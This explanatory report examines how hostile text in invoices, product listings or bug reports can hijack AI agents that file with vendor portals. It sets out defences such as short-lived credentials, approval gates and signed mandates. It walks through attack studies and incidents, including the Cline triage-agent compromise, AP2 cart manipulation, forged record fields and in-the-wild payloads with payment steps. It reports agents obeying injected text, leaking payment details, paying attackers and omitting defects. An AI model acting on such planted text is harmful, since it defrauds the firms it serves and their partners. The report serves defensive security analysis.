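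The parts maker could also give its agent portal access only while it has something to file. The Australian Signals Directorate advises replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Most supplier passwords do not expire that way, but a vault could release the food producer's login only when an invoice for that customer is due. If the monthly filing takes ten minutes, the agent would have access for only ten of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. If a poisoned invoice arrived at any other time, the agent would have no open login to misuse. Hostile text could still remain in the agent's memory or in a supplier record until the next filing, so short access works best together with separate agents.

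Human approval could cover the remaining cases, as long as the agent does not choose which submissions need it. The Australian Signals Directorate assigns that decision to the system's designers or operators. In the side panel of Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, however, the model by default screens its own actions and pauses only when that check flags one for approval. Users can choose to review every action instead.

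People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without looking, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls consent fatigue. Instead of reviewing everything, the parts maker could let routine invoices through and require approval for a new bank account, an invoice with no matching sale, or a type of file it has never sent. The person approving also needs to see the submission itself. Microsoft warns that a reviewer who did not start the agent's run probably cannot see its activity, and so cannot properly verify the request.

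### Why the receiving company cannot verify these measures

The food producer's portal receives only a valid login, some completed fields and perhaps a file, with no record of what the agent read beforehand or who approved the submission. Ganesan lists this among the recurring weaknesses in how agents use credentials, because a service cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. The food producer could send the parts maker a security questionnaire, but the answers would cover the parts maker's general practice, not a particular invoice.

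New standards could supply part of the missing information. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes Web Bot Auth, an emerging protocol that lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically when it contacts a website. This would show the food producer that a submission came from the parts maker's real agent, but not whether that agent had been hijacked.

Under Ganesan's design, the portal would also check evidence of how the agent's keys are protected and a statement, signed by a named person, of what the agent may do. For high-risk actions, it would also check that this person had approved the exact action. The food producer could then refuse a new bank account that nobody at the parts maker had approved. But Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and the portal would have to support the scheme. For routine invoices that need no fresh approval, the evidence would still cover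 only the agent's keys, software and permissions, which a poisoned invoice does not change.

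## Why does the receiving company trust what a logged-in supplier sends?

Buyers trust a logged-in supplier because that trust is nearly always justified, and checking every submission more closely would cost money and delay payments to honest firms. The food producer checked the parts maker when it registered, and the login suggests that the same company has come back. Surveys document the pressure of volume and cost fairly well, but the other reasons are mostly inferred from how portals and security tools work. How often a real buyer would accept a hijacked agent's submission is unknown.

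### Checks on the supplier and its login

A buyer checks a supplier most carefully when it first takes the supplier on. It confirms that the company exists, collects its tax and bank details, and adds it to the list of firms it can pay. People still do much of this work. In Ardent Partners' *The State of ePayables 2025* (2025), a survey of accounts payable departments, only 7% had fully automated supplier onboarding, while 41% had fully automated invoice approvals. These figures don't measure how strict the checks are, but they fit a common division of labour in which people decide which suppliers may submit and software handles more of what they send. The parts maker would still pass the onboarding checks on the day of the attack, because it is the same honest company with the same tax number.

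Like OAuth, portals are built on the assumption that a person is behind each login. An employee who files an invoice has usually looked at it, and the buyer can phone that employee with a question. When an agent files it, the buyer can still phone the company, but perhaps nobody there has seen the invoice.

The assumption that a person reads each message was never entirely accurate, since companies have exchanged invoices automatically through EDI for decades. But EDI programs send only what the company's own accounting system contains, whereas an agent's actions depend partly on what outsiders write.

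Security tools add little protection here because they mostly check for unknown users and stolen passwords, and the hijacked agent logs in as usual. Those checks are still a sensible priority. *Whispers of Wealth* cites a Verizon report in which abused credentials contributed to 22% of breaches.

### How much goes through with no person looking

The food producer receives about 475 submissions every working day. That volume favours straight-through processing, in which a submission goes from receipt to payment or posting without anyone looking at it. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) puts the average share of invoices handled this way at 38.3%, based on Ardent Partners' vendor-sponsored 2026 survey. The table compares this figure with the previous year's.

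| Measure | 2025 average | 2025 best-in-class | 2025 all others | 2026 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices processed straight-through | 35.4% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| Invoices with an exception (a problem to resolve) | 18.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| Cost per invoice | $9.84 | $2.65 | $12.42 | $9.90 |
| Days per invoice | 8.2 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| Suppliers submitting electronically | 57.4% | 67.2% | 47.3% | 45.7% |

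The rise from 35.4% to 38.3% may reflect a difference in the kinds of company surveyed rather than a trend. From the first survey to the second, the share of suppliers submitting electronically fell by nearly 12 percentage points and the average processing time rose by more than three days.

Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) defines the best-in-class group as the 20% of companies with the lowest costs and shortest processing times, so the table can't show that straight-through processing caused the savings. It does show why a finance manager would want more of it, because the best-in-class departments process about half their invoices without anyone handling them and spend about a fifth as much on each invoice as other departments.

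Software checks these invoices, and one tied to a purchase order typically goes through without human review only if it meets all the buyer's preset rules. If the food producer's 10,000 monthly submissions were all invoices and it matched the 2026 average, about 3,830 would go through this way. Reading each one for five minutes would take about 319 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees. A large company could afford that, but the reader would mostly see the order number, quantity and price that the software had already compared, so a well-made false invoice would look right to the reader too.

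A person would handle the other 6,170 invoices at some point, though perhaps only to correct an accounting code or approve a payment. The surveys cover invoices from every channel, including paper, so the share of portal invoices processed without a person is probably higher. They include no equivalent figures for catalogue entries, certificates or messages.

### Why buyers avoid questioning good suppliers

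Accounts payable staff already spend a lot of time on supplier inquiries, 21.9% on average in the 2025 survey and 12.8% in best-in-class departments. Many of these inquiries presumably come from suppliers asking about late or disputed invoices, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how much time it would take to question suppliers more often. In Bartolini's survey, 48% of respondents named slow approvals as a top challenge, and he links delayed approvals to friction with suppliers.

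The loss of goodwill is harder to measure. The food producer needs parts to keep its machines running, and a supplier that waits two extra weeks for payment because of a groundless query may serve other customers first.

Buyers still look for fraud. Ardent Partners (2026) reports that fraud attempts have risen sharply over three years, and 72% of the departments in Bartolini's survey are involved in preventing fraud. But they have to find a few bad submissions among thousands of good ones. Suppose one of the food producer's 10,000 monthly submissions is harmful, and a screening tool catches 90% of harmful submissions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The tool would flag about 100 harmless submissions a month, or roughly 110 for every harmful one it caught. Staff who investigated every flag would soon expect the next one to be false.

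A buyer can therefore reasonably trust routine submissions by default. That default is much less reasonable for the few submissions that could do great damage, such as a change of bank account, because the buyer has time to check those even if nearly all are genuine.

### What a valid login proves

A valid login shows that the sender could use the parts maker's credentials. To conclude that the parts maker intended the submission, the food producer must assume that every person and program with access to those credentials acts as the parts maker wishes. To conclude that the submission is harmless, it must also assume that the parts maker is honest and has made no mistake. If the parts maker's agent is hijacked, the first assumption is false even though the parts maker is still honest.

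Probability makes the gap more precise. A check provides evidence against an attack only if the attack is less likely to pass it than an ordinary submission is. In symbols:

odds of a hijack after the check = odds before × P(pass | hijacked) / P(pass | normal)

An impostor without the password nearly always fails the login check, so a successful login is strong evidence that the sender isn't such an impostor. But a hijacked agent logs in as reliably as a normal one, so the check doesn't change the odds of a hijack. If hijacked agents send one in 10,000 of the submissions that reach the check, they also send about one in 10,000 of those that pass it.

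A supplier that knowingly sends false invoices risks losing its contract, so the food producer has good reason to trust the parts maker's intentions. But that risk doesn't deter an attacker using the parts maker's login, because the attacker has no contract to lose.

### Signed requests and mutual certificates

Stronger identity checks would help against a hijack only if the hijacked agent were less likely to pass them. With a signed request, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The food producer checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one digit of an account number after signing, the check fails.

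Certificates also protect the connection. On an ordinary secure web connection, which uses a protocol called TLS, only the website has to present a certificate. With mutual TLS, the supplier's computer must present one too, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. But Zou, Guo and colleagues note in *InterSAGE* (2026) that mutual TLS does not show what an agent is allowed to do.

Both methods protect well against theft and tampering, but neither makes a hijacked agent less likely to pass, because the agent can still use the parts maker's key.

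### Proving which agent is acting

A signature also doesn't show which program produced the message. Someone who stole the parts maker's key could run a different program and sign its output. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose BAID, a system that makes the agent's code part of its identity. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

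Under BAID, the agent's owner registers a fingerprint of its program and settings on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The agent then proves to whoever it deals with that a face scan matched its registered owner, that its settings match the registered ones, and that the registered program carried out each step of the work in order. The proof also covers replies from outside services, so the agent can show that a reply came from OpenAI's servers, for example. A separate signed credential lists what the owner has authorised the agent to do.

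Lin and colleagues ran their prototype on a machine with an Apple M1 chip. Proving the face match took 15 seconds, proving the settings took 31 seconds, and each of three steps of work took about 40 seconds to prove. Checking the final proof, which covers all the earlier ones, took 93 milliseconds. The total proving time of nearly three minutes would be slow for a conversation but acceptable for a monthly invoice. The face scan is a bigger obstacle, because the parts maker's agent is supposed to work without anyone present.

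As with Ganesan's design, a poisoned invoice would probably leave BAID's proofs valid, because it changes only the text the program reads. The agent could therefore correctly prove that the registered program read the invoice, received a real reply from the model and filed the false submission. BAID's user check only stops the wrong person from operating the agent, although Lin and colleagues claim it prevents "command injection attacks". They did not test hostile text in a document.

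InterSAGE, a scheme that Zou and colleagues propose, instead gives each agent an identity card with separate signed statements about who developed it, what code it contains, who operates it and where it runs. A thief who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the original. The card also limits what the agent may do, and each stage from developer to operator to live session can only tighten those limits. If the parts maker allowed its agent only to file invoices, a later configuration mistake could not let it change bank details.

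Zou and colleagues say InterSAGE cannot stop a hijacked agent, one that injected text causes to misuse powers it legitimately has. They call this an "LLM-level cognitive failure rather than a protocol flaw". Their paper describes a design but reports no experiments, so it is also unclear how well the limits would work in practice.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties a signature to a specific purchase as well as to an identity. It is for shopping agents that pay merchants on a person's behalf and does not cover invoices filed in a vendor portal. But researchers have attacked it, and their results show how far signatures can protect an agent's decision.

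*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes how version 0.2 works when the user is present. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. A screen that no language model controls then shows the purchase to the user for approval. The approval produces two signed documents, a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies handling the money. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can move an approved payment to a different cart.

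A user who will be absent first signs open mandates that set limits, such as permitted payees and a maximum amount. The agent later signs the final mandates itself, and the other parties check them against those limits.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it does not count on signatures to stop it. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to keep the damage "strictly bounded". The limits only work if someone sets them, but Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty, and that the software treats an empty list as having no violations.

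### What *Whispers of Wealth* found

*Whispers of Wealth*, a January 2026 study by Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, tested whether prompt injection could influence an AP2 purchase while every signature remained valid. The researchers built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One shopped for the user, one represented the merchant, one processed the payment and one held the user's payment details. The user always asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

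In the main attack, a malicious merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instruction's effect was harder to isolate.

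In the other attack, a malicious user typed prompts meant to make the system reveal someone else's payment details. The attack succeeded in two of ten trials, and the system partly attempted the lookup in three more. It is less relevant to the food producer because the hostile text came from the user and not from a document.

The samples are small, so ten successes in ten trials could reflect a true rate as low as about 69%, and two in ten could reflect anything from about 3% to 56%. The study used one shopping request, one model and hand-written attacks, and tested no defence. It counted the main attack as successful when the product reached the top of the list, although the user still had to approve the purchase. The study shows that a recommendation can be manipulated even when the signatures are valid, but not how often a manipulated recommendation would lead to a payment.

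In September 2026, Louck and colleagues filled some of these gaps by attacking Google's unmodified reference version of AP2 0.2 with hostile text in merchants' product descriptions. They ran the tests with smaller Gemini models from the line that AP2's sample agents use by default. Text telling the agent to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of trials. Text telling it to alter the cart, such as by adding an item or changing a price, worked in 56%, and the altered carts still had valid signatures. Both rates come from the last of several rounds of rewording the text, so they reflect a practised attacker, and the system had no added defences.

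A third attack used a claim instead of an instruction. For example, the merchant wrote that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. This led the agent to recommend the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 23.3% on the older 2.5 version. The attack worked at least sometimes on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so models can resist it, but newer ones aren't necessarily more resistant.

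The researchers' defence, A-VIP, compares the agent's actions with records the agent cannot change. It stops the agent from naming another customer's account and rejects a cart whose products, prices or payee differ from the merchant's listing. In their tests, this blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It could not block the false claim about a discontinued product, because the resulting cart matched the listing. Instead, A-VIP requires the user to confirm the extra spending unless they have already set a budget.

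A vendor portal would probably have the same limitation. Suppose the parts maker's finance director signed a mandate letting the agent invoice the food producer for up to $40,000 this month, payable to the usual account. The portal could then reject a larger invoice or a new bank account. It would still accept a false $900 invoice within the limit, or an ordinary invoice with hostile text in the item description, unless it had another record to compare them with.

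### What identity does provide

If staff and the agent share a login, the agent has all the staff's rights. A separate identity for the agent would let the food producer give it fewer rights than the parts maker's finance director has. The agent might file invoices and check their status, while only a named employee could change bank details or upload a new type of document. This would limit what a hijacked agent could submit.

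Separate identities also make it easier to revoke access. If the food producer discovered an attack, it could cancel the agent's credential without locking out the employees who could help explain what happened. BAID lets an owner deregister an agent while keeping its records for later investigation. However, the harmful submission may already have gone through by the time someone notices the problem and revokes access.

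Signatures also help establish who sent what. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for its signed mandates to be used as evidence in disputes. A signed submission would show that the parts maker's agent sent the false invoice and that nobody altered it on the way. BAID and InterSAGE would also keep a tamper-evident record of the agent's steps, which could help the parts maker trace the submission back to the poisoned invoice if it still had a copy. The signatures would not identify the attacker, who never held a key.

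## Has an attack like this happened?

There is no known public report of the whole attack, from the poisoned document to the harmful submission. Most of its parts have happened separately, usually without an AI agent. Criminals have changed a supplier's bank details through its portal account and used a supplier's real mailbox to request payments. In early 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of a coding tool, probably after hijacking the AI agent that sorted the tool's bug reports.

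### A supplier's portal account in Baltimore

The closest real case to the food producer's side of the attack happened in Baltimore, where a criminal got into a city vendor's account and diverted $1,524,621. PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments* describes the account as being on the city's procurement and supplier platform.

The fraud began in December 2024 with a supplier contact form. The Record's *Scammer steals $1.5 million from Baltimore by spoofing city vendor* reports that the criminal filed the form in the name of a real employee and gained access to the vendor's Workday account. The criminal then changed the vendor's bank account to one at a different bank, and Baltimore sent two payments to the new account in February and March 2025. Baltimore Brew's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025) reports that the city learned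 of the fraud only when the criminal's bank warned it. The city recovered the second payment, but CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* puts the remaining loss at $803,384.

The criminal tricked city staff into accepting the change. The city's inspector general blamed a lack of procedures for verifying vendors. Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025) notes that Baltimore had already lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to vendor fraud in 2019 and 2022. The case shows that a false change made through a supplier's account can get past a buyer's employees and divert payments for genuine work.

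The Baltimore criminal first had to get into the account, and a stricter check on new contacts might have prevented that. The parts maker's agent already has access, so an attacker who hijacked it would skip this step. But the criminal could see the platform and fill in its forms directly, which an attacker working through a poisoned invoice cannot do.

Stolen credentials have also led to much larger thefts. In 2013, intruders copied about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Investigators established that they entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Outside analysts inferred that they then uploaded a malicious file through a supplier portal. In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. In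 both cases the thieves relied on trust between business partners, but they had to steal credentials first.

### False requests from a supplier's real mailbox

Criminals more often reach a buyer's finance office by email. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to make someone send money to the wrong place. When the hacked account belongs to a real supplier, security firms call the attack vendor email compromise.

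The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Total losses rose by 10%, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. These figures cover only what victims reported.

These figures show that diverting payments is a large and profitable crime, but not how often criminals do it through a supplier's real account. The FBI's tables do not separate those cases from ones that use imitation addresses, and the category also covers victims who are not companies. One was an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received instructions, supposedly from the company handling the sale, to wire more than $1.3 million.

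The figures also cannot show whether anyone has hijacked a finance agent. The FBI labels 22,364 of the year's complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, but it discusses them under the heading of AI used in cybercrime. It has no crime type for an attack on the victim's own AI agent. If the food producer paid a thief because of a hijacked agent at the parts maker, its complaint would probably look like any other complaint about payment fraud.

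A case from May 2025 closely resembles the running example, except that it involved no AI agent. IRONSCALES's *Compromised Vendor M365 Account Issues Fraudulent Banking-Change Instructions Across Four Mailboxes* describes an attacker who took over the Microsoft email account of an industrial supplier in California. Over three days, the attacker wrote to four mailboxes at a customer, a maker of specialty ingredients, asking it to confirm new bank details and pay soon. The messages came from the supplier's real address, on a domain registered in 1999, and passed the standard checks for whether an email comes from the domain it claims. They contained no link or attachment for a scanner to examine.

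The only account comes from IRONSCALES, which sells the email security software that it says caught the messages, so the customer did not pay. The account does not name the supplier or the customer. According to the company, the software detected that a known contact was asking several mailboxes about a change of bank details, which was unusual for that sender. A hijacked agent might submit a single change through a portal, where the buyer changes its records in one place and would not see that pattern.

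Criminals without a supplier's account leave more clues. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails that each asked an accounts payable department to pay nearly $50,000. The emails appeared to come from the target company's chief executive and included a forged invoice in the name of ServiceNow, a software company. The attacker had registered an imitation ServiceNow domain on 31 July, and the supposedly forwarded messages lacked details that real forwarded emails contain. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into ServiceNow. A submission from the parts maker's agent would have neither an imitation domain nor a false sender.

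### The Cline coding tool

The best-documented case involving a company's own AI agent concerns Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the bug reports that users file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer it ran on.

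The agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a new version. However, *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains that the agent's job shared stored files with another automated job, which published a new version every night and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who hijacked the agent could plant files in the shared storage that could steal the credentials once the nightly job loaded them.

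Keeping the two jobs separate did not protect Cline, because hostile material could pass between them through their shared storage. The parts maker could make the same mistake if it split its finance agent in two and let both agents share storage.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026. He tried several times to get an answer but received none, and published the details on 9 February. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) also describes a test of the first step on a copy of the project. The agent followed hostile instructions in the title of a bug report every time, but Khan does not say how many times he tried it.

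That result is surprising because the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and single attacks on that model succeeded only 4.7% of the time in benchmark results that The Decoder reported. Cline's setup probably explains much of the difference. It inserted the title of each bug report directly into the agent's instructions, so the model received a stranger's words as part of its owner's request. A finance agent that copied email subject lines into its instructions could be just as easy to hijack, even if its model scored well in tests.

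Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that installing the tool also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

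The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a company blog's estimate of 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says the package contained no malicious code and nobody took user data. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who rated the impact as low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

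Hostile text likely, but not certainly, hijacked Cline's agent. The blog that LWN quotes states it as fact, but Khan says the first step remains unclear. He found signs that someone tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in. He also received an anonymous email on 10 February from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Rizwan explains how the flaw could have exposed the token, but does not identify a bug report that hijacked the agent.

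Even if the attacker got in through hostile text, the attack differed from the one on the parts maker. The attacker stole a token and used it directly, whereas the parts maker's agent would make the submission itself. The victims were users installing an update rather than a business partner accepting an invoice. But both attacks exploit the same kind of trust. The registry accepted the package because the token was valid, and users installed it because it came from Cline's usual source.

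### Hostile text on public websites

Attackers have also begun to write text for any AI agent that happens to read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples in web content that the security firm Forcepoint reported in April 2026.

Some of these did little harm, such as one that told AI systems not to answer questions about a page and another that told them to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting work. Others tried to make an agent delete files or reveal a secret key. The example closest to invoice fraud gave a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and complete payment steps. Forcepoint's researcher took this detail as a sign that the author meant it for immediate use.

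The discovery proves that someone wrote the text, but not that any agent obeyed it. Many of the examples also used stock phrases telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Filters and newer models usually resist such blunt commands.

Two websites found by the security firm Zscaler in mid-2026 used a subtler approach. SC Media reported that one offered a Python library (a package of ready-made code) and asked visitors to pay for a developer key. Hidden text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying in cryptocurrency. The site presented the payment as a normal step towards something the user wanted, much like the requests that worked on GPT-5 in the tests by Hofer and colleagues.

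The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept it small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The attacker's GitHub account had ten code repositories linked to similar websites, which used pretexts such as settling a copyright dispute or buying a market analysis.

Zscaler tested the site on an agent in a sealed environment, running the agent with 26 different models. Four made the payment: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This is the share of models that one page fooled, not the success rate of repeated attacks. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that the site had fooled anyone's agent.

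All of these examples were on websites. An attacker targeting the parts maker could email the text to its finance office, where an agent that reads every invoice would almost certainly process it. But the attacker would also have to adapt the text to a finance agent's work and get the agent to file something with a customer. Neither Forcepoint's examples nor Zscaler's sites were designed to do that.

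### What *The Promptware Kill Chain* found

The most useful collection of cases is an academic study from early 2026. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They use "promptware" for hostile text that behaves like malicious software, and divide an attack into seven possible stages:

1. Getting the text into the model's input.
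2. Overcoming the model's refusal to do something harmful.
3. Exploring the system for useful data and tools.
4. Surviving into later sessions, for example in the agent's memory.
5. Fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Spreading to other agents, users or programs, which security researchers call lateral movement.
7. Carrying out the harm the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases included more than five. The table shows how the number of stages changed.

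| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four or five stages | Cases with lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 22 | 11 |

In their summary, Brodt and colleagues report that at least 21 cases reached four or more stages, while their detailed counts add up to the 22 shown here. They conclude that the threat is "not merely theoretical". That fairly describes what attackers could do to real products, but most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, not crimes. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, so the rise in complexity may partly reflect which attacks attracted attention.

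None of the 36 cases involves an invoice that sends an agent into a vendor portal, but several resemble one step of that attack. In August 2025, researchers showed that hostile text in a GitHub bug report could make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, leak a user's Gmail messages and send phishing emails. Like the agents in the MUZZLE tests, Comet moved from one service to another with the user's own access, but Comet is a commercial product.

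The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, spread from one user to another through AI email assistants. A hostile message made an assistant copy it into outgoing mail, where it could take over the recipients' assistants. Brodt and colleagues point out that recipients cannot distinguish a compromised assistant's messages from genuine ones. The parts maker's attacker would depend on the same effect, but through a portal instead of email.

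In other cases of lateral movement, the agent reached only its own user's other tools. In one, a hostile calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate smart home devices and use Zoom for surveillance. Such cases give little evidence about whether an agent can harm another company.

Very few of the cases involved stolen money. According to Brodt and colleagues, the first real financial loss was a $47,000 transfer in November 2024 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. The attacker wrote to the agent directly rather than hiding an indirect injection in a document.

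The number of stages also doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is. An attack on the parts maker might need only three, because the text would have to enter the agent's input, reach the food producer through the portal and cause harm there. The text would not need to persist into later sessions or fetch new instructions. It might not need to overcome a refusal either. Brodt and colleagues note that this stage is unnecessary when the attacker asks for something the model would normally do, and filing an invoice is such a request.

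### Why no complete case may be known

One likely reason is that few suitable targets exist yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents as only beginning to interact across organisations. Few products both read invoices from strangers and file the company's own, as the parts maker's agent does. If such products become common, the record from years when few companies used them will be a poor guide to the risk.

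Criminals also have easier options. The Baltimore thief needed a form and an employee's name, and the attacker in the IRONSCALES case needed access to one mailbox. Neither had to find out which companies use AI agents or write text that would work on a particular model. Simple payment fraud brings in an average of $123,000 per reported case, so a thief has little reason to try something more complicated. An attacker who wanted to reach many companies at once, or to deliver hostile text to a partner's AI agent, would have more reason to try.

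An attack may also have happened without anyone recognising it. The food producer would see a valid login and a false submission, and would probably suspect a dishonest employee or a stolen password. To identify a hijack, someone at the parts maker would have to keep the poisoned invoice and connect it to what the agent did next. Even at Cline, where a researcher was watching the project's public records for signs of an attack, the first step remains uncertain. A finance department's records are private, and few outsiders would have reason to examine them.

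## What if another AI agent reads the submission?

If the food producer uses an AI agent to read what suppliers submit, the attacker's text can hijack that agent too. This second hijack can do more damage to the food producer than the first, because the producer's agent has the producer's own permissions. Researchers have shown that text in a supplier's document can change what a model reports, and that agents often obey messages from other agents, but they have not tested either effect through a vendor portal. The evidence that an attack could spread from company to company comes from calculations and from tests within a few agent programs.

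### How the second hijack works

The parts maker's hijacked agent files an invoice with hostile text in a free-text field, such as an item description, and the portal stores the invoice. Later, the food producer's agent loads it, perhaps to match it to an order or to answer a supplier's question. The agent can mistake the hostile text for one of the food producer's own instructions, just as the parts maker's agent did with the poisoned invoice that hijacked it.

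The parts maker's login could only submit material, but the receiving agent may give the attacker new powers, such as approving an invoice, marking a safety certificate as checked, editing a supplier's record or reading what other suppliers charge. That makes it a second confused deputy. If the agent can only write summaries for an employee, the attacker gets no more than a misleading summary.

The attack works only if both hijacks succeed and the parts maker's agent passes the text on intact. If, for example, each hijack succeeds 5% of the time and the agent passes the text on intact half the time, the whole attack works about once in 800 attempts. An attacker could avoid the first hijack by emailing the food producer directly or registering as a supplier. Going through the parts maker is harder, but the text then comes from a supplier the food producer already knows.

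An outsider probably used text to hijack Cline's bug-report agent in a similar way. That agent read reports from anyone, but a vendor portal accepts submissions only from registered suppliers.

### Tests on supplier documents

The tests closest to the food producer's situation used industrial paperwork. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards of Purdue University examined whether injected text could corrupt the records that language models produce from such documents. They gave five models six kinds of work, including summarising hazards from a supplier's safety data sheet, writing quality-control reports and extracting data from vendors' quotes. Their five types of injection told the model to ignore part of its task, leave something out, state something false, break the required format or leak information.

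The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. For the procurement task, the extraction of data from vendors' quotes, the rate was 62.8%. The choice of model mattered far more than the task:

| Model | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The first three are small open models, and they raise the average. The last one appears as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the paper's list of models but as Claude Sonnet 5 in its results.

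In half the trials, the researchers hid the injection in the document, and it succeeded 57.0% of the time. In the other half, they added it to the end of the model's instructions, and it succeeded 73.2% of the time. A supplier can normally control only the document, so the 57.0% rate is the relevant one for a portal.

False information was the hardest type of attack to resist. GPT-4o accepted it in every trial. Claude Sonnet accepted it in 45% of trials, but no other type succeeded against Claude Sonnet more than 5% of the time. This matches the earlier finding that models that ignore injected commands can still accept a false bill.

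An attacker can put a false price in the parts maker's own quote without an injection, because the model is supposed to copy the supplier's price. An injection is more useful for changing something the supplier should not decide, such as whether a quote meets the buyer's requirements. It can also make the model leave out information, which worked in 78% of the quality-control trials. An employee who reads a report that omits a defect has no reason to question it.

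Claude Sonnet sometimes caught the injection and reported it. In one procurement trial, it noted an instruction to change the price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040. In another trial, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but the warning repeated the number and so leaked it.

The models in these tests only produced text, and the researchers counted an attack as successful when the output contained a telltale sign of the injection. The rates therefore measure how often hostile text corrupted a record. At the food producer, a corrupted record would do harm only once a person or program acted on it. With straight-through processing, a program could do so before anyone looked at the record.

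### Forged records instead of orders

Many defences against injection look for text that gives the model instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that contains no instructions and instead forges information the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of a message's author.

Software usually gives a model each record as a set of labelled fields, with punctuation marking where each one begins and ends. A vendor portal would fill in some fields itself, such as the supplier's name and the approval status, and the supplier would fill in others, such as comments. In an agent data injection attack, the attacker writes a comment that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. An ordinary program would treat all of this text as one comment because it follows exact rules about punctuation,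 but a language model has no such rules and may read part of the text as a second record, in which the attacker has filled in the fields that only the portal should control.

At the food producer, a supplier's comment could imitate a note from the purchasing manager confirming a higher price. The receiving agent would then be doing its normal job with the manager's apparent approval. This example is an inference, because Choi and colleagues tested other kinds of records, such as emails, calendar entries and comments on software projects.

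The researchers, most of them at Seoul National University, added 108 of these attacks to the AgentDojo test environment. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence, 49.1% of them succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions. The two sets had different goals, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

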